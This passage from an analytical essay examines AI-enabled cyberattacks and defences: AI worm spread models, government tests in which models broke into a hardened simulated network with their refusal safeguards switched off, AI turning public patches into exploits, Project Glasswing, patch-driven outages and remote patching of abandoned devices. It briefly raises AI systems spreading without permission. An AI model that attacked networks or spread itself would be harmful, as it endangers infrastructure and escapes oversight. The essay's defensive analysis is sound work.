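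In the growth formula K = r·V/A, this changes V, the vulnerable population. For Code Red, V was the number of machines with one flaw. For an AI worm, it is the number with at least one weakness that the model can find and use. Suppose there are m such weaknesses and each is present on a share p of all machines, independently of the others. The vulnerable share is then

1 − (1 − p)^m

In a hypothetical case with ten independent weaknesses, each present on 10% of machines, about 65% of machines have at least one. If every owner fixes the same weakness, that share falls only to 61%, whereas a worm that relied on that weakness alone could no longer infect any machines. Real weaknesses are not independent, because neglected machines tend to have several. That would make the 65% smaller, but fixing one weakness would also make even fewer machines safe.

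Defences that don't depend on which flaw a worm exploits, such as firewalls and traffic limits, keep more of their value. But an AI worm inside an office network would face fewer of them, as Conficker did.

The prototype spread slowly, taking about five days to infect half of the test network because it had to probe each new machine carefully, Gizmodo reports. For an assumed network of 100 machines with one infected at the start, the logistic model gives a doubling time of about 18 hours. Defenders could then have stopped the worm by cleaning each infected machine within about a day on average, compared with 33 minutes for Code Red. A different network size would not change these figures much. The researchers expect such worms to get faster as models improve and more devices can run them.

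How far these results apply to real networks depends on how closely the test machines resembled real ones and on whether anyone is defending those networks. Lie called the work a "wake-up call", as people had called the earlier worms, but he also thinks AI can help repair the weaknesses it finds.

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic warned that small AI models might be only months away from spreading like worms across household gadgets. Its researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman based the estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet that had infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap Android TV boxes. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports that they expect such a worm to take days to copy itself but to be hard to stamp out, because it would have no central off switch. Defenders contained Conficker by registering its controllers' domain names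 and WannaCry by registering a single one, but neither method would work against such a worm. Daily cleaning would also be unrealistic, since most owners of an infected TV box would not know it was infected.

Zhou and Freeman call their estimate rough because it is based on one type of device and one past botnet. A Japanese trade article, クラウド Watch's *Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も* (2026), reports criticism that Anthropic was stoking fear. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful and that they need it to defend themselves. The June prototype gives the warning some support from outside Anthropic, though it did not run on TV boxes.

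### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

The best measurement of what the strongest models can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks with advice from the NCSC. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of these networks, Zero Energy, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so.

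Tests of this kind usually contain a deliberate way in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose design had gone through a security review. No one had planted a route for the models to find, but they found one anyway.

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. These results give 95% confidence that the model's success rate on that network is at least 78% (0.05^(1/12) = 0.78).

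However, this result came from one network, under test conditions that favored the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company's staff might notice an intruder within five hours, although Ukraine's largest phone company failed to notice one for seven months. Because of the setup error, we can't know how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. The error may account for some of their success on this network, but it can't explain the difference from April, when the best model had only just beaten a much easier one.

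Britain's NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). This advice is sensible because a design review had evidently missed a weakness that the models could find for a modest sum, and an owner with access to the same models could find it before an attacker does.

### Project Glasswing

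Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April with 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, gave defenders early access to a strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic let these partners use the model to search important software for flaws, but did not release it to the public. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

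Anthropic said it started the project because of the new model's abilities, and did not cite the previous autumn's espionage campaign. The most ambitious defensive effort of the period was therefore a response to a danger the company had seen in its own laboratory, whereas Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall only after the Blaster worm.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Checking the flaws, telling the developers and writing patches now took longer than finding them. In June the company offered about 150 more organisations access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

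Figures on repairs exist mainly for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain.

| Open-source flaws, to 22 May 2026 | Disclosed to maintainers | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All severities | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| High or critical severity | 530 | 75 | 14% |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that gives the totals for 281 projects, adds that the 97 patches amount to less than 1% of all the flaws found. That comparison is unfair, because the 10,000 flaws include many in the partners' own programs, which the 97 patches don't cover. The 6% is also an early figure, since the project was only six weeks old and maintainers can't have had most of the reports for long. They do seem to have dealt with the serious flaws first.

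Even so, the maintainers were struggling. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly so that they had time to design patches. Maintainers were also receiving a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people. In 2002, the developers of OpenSSL had only a few serious flaws to fix and released patches at once, so the delay came from owners installing them. With Glasswing, flaws wait first for maintainers to write a patch and then for owners to install it. The figure of 97 covers only the first step.

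Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. He finds the low number of patches odd and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. There are good reasons to keep an unpatched flaw secret, but the secrecy leaves outsiders relying on the company's own count. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck notes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Anthropic published a list of its disclosures on 22 May and did not update it until the project was almost five months old.

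Nobody has yet shown that Glasswing reduced the number of successful attacks. Each of its 10,000 findings requires a separate repair, which removes one flaw. The benefit could be greater if developers made AI searches a permanent step before every release, much as Microsoft did with security checks in its Security Development Lifecycle. New products would then ship with fewer flaws, and fewer vulnerable machines would come into use. If the partners search their old code once and stop, new code will gradually introduce more flaws.

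### Outages from hurried patching

The flood of newly found flaws also put pressure on the people installing patches. On 17 November 2026, a system that NSA staff use to share classified information went down, at the end of a week of outages at banks, technology companies and the US aviation authority. ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, saw no evidence of an attack. He and other sources linked the NSA failure to the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026) reports that the network seemed to be working again by 20 November.

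AI's part in the outages is less well established than that of patching. *AI May Be Breaking Everything* (Gil, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report, based on unnamed sources, that the NSA and Wall Street executives had told Congress that fixes for AI-discovered flaws caused the recent outages. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that Clayton and other officials blamed faster patching at a public hearing on 18 November but did not say that AI had found the flaws. Clayton also called the outages unrelated, which Representative James Walkinshaw disputed. Microsoft said that its own outage had nothing to do with AI. The NSA outage is therefore the only one that a named official has attributed to hurried patching. Hurried patching is a plausible cause of the others, but the companies have mostly not confirmed it in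 public.

The rush could cause trouble. If one patch in a hundred breaks something, an organisation that installs 50 at once has about a 40% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99^50). Installing them one at a time would cause as many failures, but staff would know which patch to remove, and other people might have found the faulty ones first. Older systems make this worse. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with ageing computers not designed for the current threat.

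Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, defended the "breakneck pace" of patching as vital even if it caused more outages. He may well be right, because the officials saw no sign that attackers had taken advantage of the disruption, and three days without an internal network is usually better than an intruder who stays for months. But managers who remember the outage may delay the next urgent patch, as some did after earlier faulty updates.

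### Access, rules and budgets

Most of the defensive work since November 2025 has been finding and fixing individual flaws. The main change in products has been limiting access to the AI models themselves. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted experts. Like a good default setting, these restrictions protect people who have done nothing themselves.

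But they last only until attackers have something equally good. Egan and Nie wrote in February that freely downloadable Chinese models were only months behind the best ones, and that one of DeepSeek's was 12 times as likely as leading American models of the time to follow malicious instructions. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If that is right, downloadable models caught up with the April version of Mythos Preview at about the time the Swiss attacks began. The timing may be a coincidence, because those attacks exploited simple weaknesses and probably didn't need a model that strong.

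Rule changes are harder to connect with the incidents. The Swiss 24-hour limit is advisory, and the American three-day deadline, though binding, applies whether or not attackers use AI. According to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a joint government centre in Britain has been trying out frontier models on the public sector's own defences. This is a start on giving defenders the same tools as attackers.

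In early 2025, before any of the AI cases, the Trump administration dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could have helped investigate them. From 2022 the board had brought officials and companies together to investigate major incidents. After Chinese hackers got into government email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, the board blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", and Microsoft said it was working on all 16 of the board's recommendations. The board secured these promises of product changes even though its members were part-time and it had no power to demand evidence. Egan and Nie want a stronger successor for AI incidents, with full-time staff and subpoena power. Australia has meanwhile set up its own review board, which drew on the American one.

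CISA's budget has also fallen. At the November hearing, Walkinshaw complained that the government had cut the agency's staff and money dramatically while attacks were rising. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, replied that new technology let CISA do its job anyway, but he didn't say which technology. Members of both parties pressed him to hire more people. By contrast, the Defense Department founded a response team within about a month of the Morris worm.

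## Would early AI-enabled attacks protect against later ones

People called the Morris worm, Code Red and WannaCry wake-up calls, and some now hope for the same effect from AI. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur writing in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, wants AI to be "our wake-up call" about long-standing failings. For early AI-enabled attacks to work like an inoculation against later ones, five things have to be true:

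1. The early attacks are mild enough to survive.
2. People notice them and understand how they happened.
3. Defenders fix the causes as well as cleaning up.
4. The fixes also work against stronger attacks.
5. Defenders finish before the stronger attacks arrive.

Someone who was 80% sure of each premise, and thought them independent, should be only about 33% sure of all five (0.8^5). They aren't independent, because an organisation that investigates an attack properly is also more likely to fix its causes. A partial failure would leave some of the benefit, but the full benefit still requires all five premises to hold.

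### The first serious attack may not be mild

The early worms did limited damage, partly because of what their creators intended and partly because of luck. Hutchins, for example, stopped WannaCry by accident. NotPetya was far more destructive. The known AI-enabled break-ins of 2025 and 2026 have also been survivable, but the next ones may not be.

Newman thinks capable attackers' restraint, rather than good security, is why infrastructure rarely fails. He calls the hidden danger a "cyberattack overhang". His main evidence is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that US agencies found in the networks of ports, energy suppliers and water systems, apparently preparing for later sabotage. A state that could cut off a rival's water usually has reasons not to, such as fear of retaliation, but a terrorist group with an AI agent may have none, and its first successful attack could be severe.

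Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, suggests the opposite, that better defences may explain why no major AI-powered attack has happened despite rising international tension. Volt Typhoon counts against this for American infrastructure, since the intruders were already inside. Elsewhere, we can't tell from a low number of attacks whether attackers are holding back or failing.

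Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, add that before AI there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to break into them, so most careless companies escaped attack. Cheap AI agents would end that shortage of attackers even if the companies' security stayed the same.

### Recognising a warning

A worm that floods networks or locks computers is hard to miss, but an AI agent that quietly copies files may go unnoticed for months. Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to become harder to identify. Investigators look for reused tools and typical working hours, but an AI agent can write new tools and work around the clock. Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, agrees that some of these clues may disappear, but expects investigators to keep relying mainly on intercepted messages, motive and who owns the servers.

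To secure a network, defenders need to know how an attacker got in more than who it was or whether they used AI. AI's role matters much more to people who hope that a warning shot will change AI policy. By this they mean a harmful but survivable event that could prompt action against a greater danger of the same kind. Some advocates of halting frontier AI development have set out criteria for an effective warning shot. The table applies those criteria to an attack that uses AI to disrupt critical infrastructure, and largely follows the advocates' own assessment.

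| What a warning shot needs | AI-enabled attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|
| It happens, and early enough | Likely, since attackers without AI have already cut off power and fuel |
| People feel its effects | Yes, if it interrupts a service they depend on |
| It is sudden | Doubtful, because attacks may get worse gradually |
| It is unexpected | Doubtful after years of warnings, unless the harm is unusually severe |
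| People blame AI | Fairly likely, if AI providers' records or the attack's speed reveal it |
| People turn against AI development | Unlikely, because they may want more AI for defence |

Advocates of a good policy also need to have it ready when the event happens. The paper that sets out these criteria concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so governments shouldn't wait for one. That seems right for the response it favours, restraining AI development. It is too pessimistic for network security, which can improve without a backlash against AI. A blackout that led every electricity company to install better defences would have worked as a warning about networks, even if it did nothing to restrain AI development.

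Public attention also depends more on disruption than on how advanced an attack is. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline anyway, and drivers queued for petrol. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid was more advanced, but it cut power for only a few hours and drew little lasting attention outside the security field. So an attack that reveals a serious weakness may attract little attention if service is restored quickly.

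People can also get used to attacks, as they did with Slammer, and they could get used to the flaws that AI is now finding. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, count at least 25 names for the surge in these flaws, among them "Vulnpocalypse" and "Patchmageddon". Lindsey Cerkovnik, then in charge of vulnerability response at CISA, objected in August that joke names make a serious problem sound unsolvable. Habituation can have benefits, since an organisation that treats urgent patches as routine may handle them better than one that panics each time. But it also makes any single attack less likely to persuade managers to pay for a larger change.

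### Who fixes the causes

Companies tend to spend much more on security after a successful attack on them, according to Murphy and Stone. An attack on another company seems to have less effect. Experian, a direct competitor of Equifax, suffered a breach of similar size a few years before Equifax's own breach in 2017. An internal audit at Equifax had also found eight deficiencies in how it handled patches, and recommended automatic patching and a full inventory of its computers. The company had set deadlines for this work but had not done it when the attackers got in. After the breach, it replaced its top managers and rebuilt its security department.

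If other companies behave this way, early attacks mostly protect the companies they hit from later ones. Murphy and Stone cite a study of American healthcare by Kwon and Johnson, who found that voluntary investment made before an attack was the best predictor of good security. Companies that invest early may simply be better run, so this finding doesn't prove that the timing of the investment improved their security.

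Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations that rely on old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. British government figures from 2025, eight years after WannaCry, suggest that such organisations are common. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained staff in security in the previous year.

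Utilities and hospitals often have the same problems and less money. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. A small water company can't do that. Newman says that CISA often needs subpoenas just to find out who owns a vulnerable infrastructure system, and that owners leave most of the problems it detects unfixed for the rest of the year. Maschmeyer is optimistic about well-funded defenders but expects poorer organisations to "bear the brunt" of AI-enabled attacks.

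### The case that AI will help defenders more

The best reason for optimism is that one repair can protect many organisations. Curl, a free program for transferring data, has billions of installations. If its developers fix a flaw, nobody else has to find it, though existing copies still need updating. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* recommends giving priority to defences like this, which protect many users at little cost. The Windows firewall was another such defence.

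AI can also repair flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun sending out updates. Lohn expects AI to help clean up old code, install patches faster and check that networks follow security standards, tasks that overwhelm defenders today.

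Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give a mathematical argument for a long-run defensive advantage. Suppose a system has N flaws, and that attackers find A of them and defenders D, each searching at random. If defenders fix everything they find, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know about is

S = A(1 − D/N)

for A and D up to N. When both sides search equally hard, S first rises and then falls. With little searching, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so attackers have many to themselves. With a lot of searching, defenders have found nearly everything, and the attackers' discoveries are useless.

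The formula treats finding a flaw as the same thing as fixing it, which the worm record contradicts. Let f be the share of the defenders' discoveries that owners have actually fixed on their machines. The attackers then have A(1 − fD/N) usable flaws. For a system with 100 flaws, that gives:

| Flaws found by each side | All fixed (f = 1) | 60% fixed | 40% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
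| 30 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| 80 | 16 | 42 | 54 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

If owners fix every flaw that defenders find, attackers do best when each side has found half of the flaws. If owners fix less than half of what defenders find, attackers keep gaining as both sides get better at searching, until every flaw has been found. Faster repair would therefore help many organisations more than a better tool for finding flaws.

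Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and say that defenders would win decisively only if they found flaws faster than new ones appeared. It isn't certain that they would, since AI coding tools are adding to the backlog of security work, according to the Open Source Security Foundation's post *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026).

Another of their assumptions is probably too pessimistic about defenders. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will often find the same flaws, so a defender's repair is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker has also found. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, gives some evidence of this in an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). He lists duplicate reports as a problem, because several people run the same tools on his code. Those duplicates also suggest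 that repairing what the tools find will hinder attackers who use them.

Overall, Lohn thinks AI will probably make systems harder to attack if defenders can keep up with the discovery of new flaws. In the longer study behind his brief, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), he examines nine arguments for an attacker advantage and nine for a defender advantage, and finds no single answer. Aspen Digital looked for trends across the whole internet and thinks defenders "may finally be gaining momentum", especially in software security.

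Maschmeyer is more confident. He argues that attackers rely on deception and defenders on detection, and that AI is much better at detection. His claim in April 2026 that AI models struggle to produce original attacks already looks out of date. That same month, the post *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat* described how Mythos Preview had, without human help, combined four flaws to break out of a browser's protections. The Zero Energy test in December also counts against him, but no security team was watching that network, so it provides little evidence on whether AI helps defenders notice intruders.

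### Repairs that help attackers

Fixing a flaw can also show attackers where it is. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before users receive the new version. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested what an attacker could do in that interval with GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. For all six Firefox releases they tried, the model found the security fixes among ordinary changes, worked out the flaws behind them, and built a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer. This took about $1,000 of computing per release.

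Attackers compared patches with old code to find flaws long before AI, but doing so took skill and time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that even small public clues may now be enough for attackers to find a flaw, so developers can no longer count on secrecy while they prepare a fix. Each fix protects those who install it quickly but may temporarily put everyone else in more danger. Murphy and Stone add that AI could give attackers several ways into the same target, so closing one would not stop them.

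The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) explains that attackers may keep an advantage because they need to complete every step on only one route into a network, while defenders have to guard all the routes. In a hypothetical network with ten independent routes of three steps each, an attacker whose steps each work 20% of the time has about an 8% chance of breaking in. If AI raises each step's success rate to 40%, that chance rises to 48%. Defenders could cut it to 12% by closing eight of the routes, or to 23% by adding a fourth step to every route. Both measures work against any flaw along a route, so of all the responses to an early attack, they are the most likely to help against a later one.

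Recovery plans don't depend on which flaw an attack exploits either. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and remedying the damage. Its remedies for attacks on infrastructure include backup systems and plans for rapid repair. After NotPetya, Maersk's staff kept most of its cargo moving manually, and Lohn wants critical systems to keep manual controls so that staff can do the same in future attacks.

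### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the best AI models and its wide availability. The buffer exists because the first model with a new capability is expensive to build, but matching it soon becomes much cheaper. In the meantime, defenders know roughly what attackers will be able to do and can prepare. Toner suggests training infrastructure operators, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

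The buffer may last only months. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model four months after o1's preview. Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. Most of the changes that followed earlier outbreaks took longer.

| Change | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Qualys's customers close 65% of known-exploited flaws (2025) | 4 weeks from CISA listing |
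| Number of machines exposed to BlueKeep halves | about 9 months |
| Windows firewall on by default after Blaster | 12 months |
| Number of machines infected with Conficker halves | about 18 months |
| A million NHS devices under central monitoring after WannaCry | 28 months |
| California's password law in force after Mirai | over 3 years |
| Britain's password ban in force after Mirai | over 7 years |

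Seven months is enough for a diligent owner to install an existing patch, but it would have been too short for any of the product or institutional changes in the table. Even for BlueKeep, which drew prominent official warnings, only about two-fifths of the exposed machines would no longer have been exposed after seven months.

The comparison is a little unfair to defenders, because a buffer lets them start before an outbreak, and they already have firewalls and automatic updates that took years to introduce. But they can't use the whole buffer to install patches, because somebody has to find and fix the flaws first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft had to reduce thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Stenberg says that each report takes hours to days to assess,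 though the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the flaw.

Hendrix and Faler report that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that the surge in patches has peaked. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, expects worse within months and says "there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure". Both may be right, Torvalds about well-maintained software and Clinton about old industrial equipment.

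Toner thinks companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of dangerous capabilities for a limited time, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting them, so that preparation starts earlier. Toner doesn't think governments can indefinitely keep such capabilities from spreading. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that resilience spreads defences across society, whereas restricting access relies on a single chokepoint. It also warns that governments that don't invest in resilience now may have to take harsher measures later.

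Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, particularly if several new threats arrive together or someone finds a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. Toner also expects adaptation to help less against the risk that people lose control of very capable AI systems, because society has no experience with that problem. Well-patched networks might slow down an AI system trying to spread without permission, but they wouldn't make its goals any safer, and they would do nothing against a biological weapon designed with AI. A government could therefore respond well to an AI-enabled blackout and be no better prepared for these dangers.

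### Practising without a real attack

Owners can learn much of what an attack would teach them without waiting for one. Lohn recommends exercises in which the managers of critical systems talk through an emergency, such as an AI system suddenly finding many flaws of the same kind before any fixes exist. They would decide in advance who to call and who may switch off a critical system to protect it. Nobody had made these decisions before the Morris worm. An exercise can save hours during an attack, though it doesn't remove any flaws.

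Authorised testing can find flaws without harming anyone, as Ament and colleagues' attack on Firefox did. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that Firefox 159 has fixed the flaw. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla also moved to a faster release cycle in September. The test results came out later, so they can't have prompted the change, but quicker releases leave attackers less time to exploit any published fix. If Mozilla keeps to the faster cycle, it will be a lasting security improvement made without a disaster to prompt it.

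However, tests are easy to ignore, as Equifax's slow response to its audit shows. A test is more likely to lead to repairs if somebody can set a deadline and check the result. Newman would also require organisations to report security lapses and near misses, as airlines do, so that others could learn from them.

He goes further and suggests that defenders scan the whole internet for weaknesses, as attackers already do. Shadowserver and a few companies do some of this. But no organisation is responsible for the job, there is no reliable way to find a machine's owner, and the owner may not know how to fix it. Researchers who scan without permission also risk legal trouble, even if they mean well.

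Hundreds of millions of devices are vulnerable, and abandoned ones are the hardest to protect because nobody will act on a warning about them. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) compares the internet to a body without an immune system. The "antibotty" proposal that grew out of this work would patch abandoned devices remotely, without waiting for their owners, and so deal with equipment that warnings, deadlines and new laws can't reach.

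The Welchia worm, released in 2003 to patch vulnerable computers, caused serious disruption, though a careful programme could test its patches and limit its traffic. The legal objection is harder to answer, because changing someone's computer without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the change is an improvement. The FBI needed a court order even to delete Qakbot, a known piece of malware, which is less risky than rewriting a device's software.

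Patches can also break devices. TechFinitive's *When it comes to keeping up with AI-powered updates* asks who would deal with half a million routers broken by an update. If the programme patched 500 million devices, a failure rate of one in a thousand would break that many. Some of them might control medical or industrial equipment, and their manufacturers may no longer exist to repair them. Attackers would also want to take over any system that could change so many devices, just as they took over M.E.Doc's updates.

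A more modest version seems workable. Deutsche Telekom updated its customers' routers after Mirai because it already had the right and the means. Lawmakers could require new devices to update themselves, and require makers to hand over responsibility for updates before they stop supporting a product. For devices already abandoned, internet providers could filter dangerous traffic, and courts could authorise remote repairs case by case when the danger is serious and someone has tested the patch on the same device model. That would be slow, but governments could set up the procedure now so that they don't have to improvise one during an AI-enabled worm outbreak.
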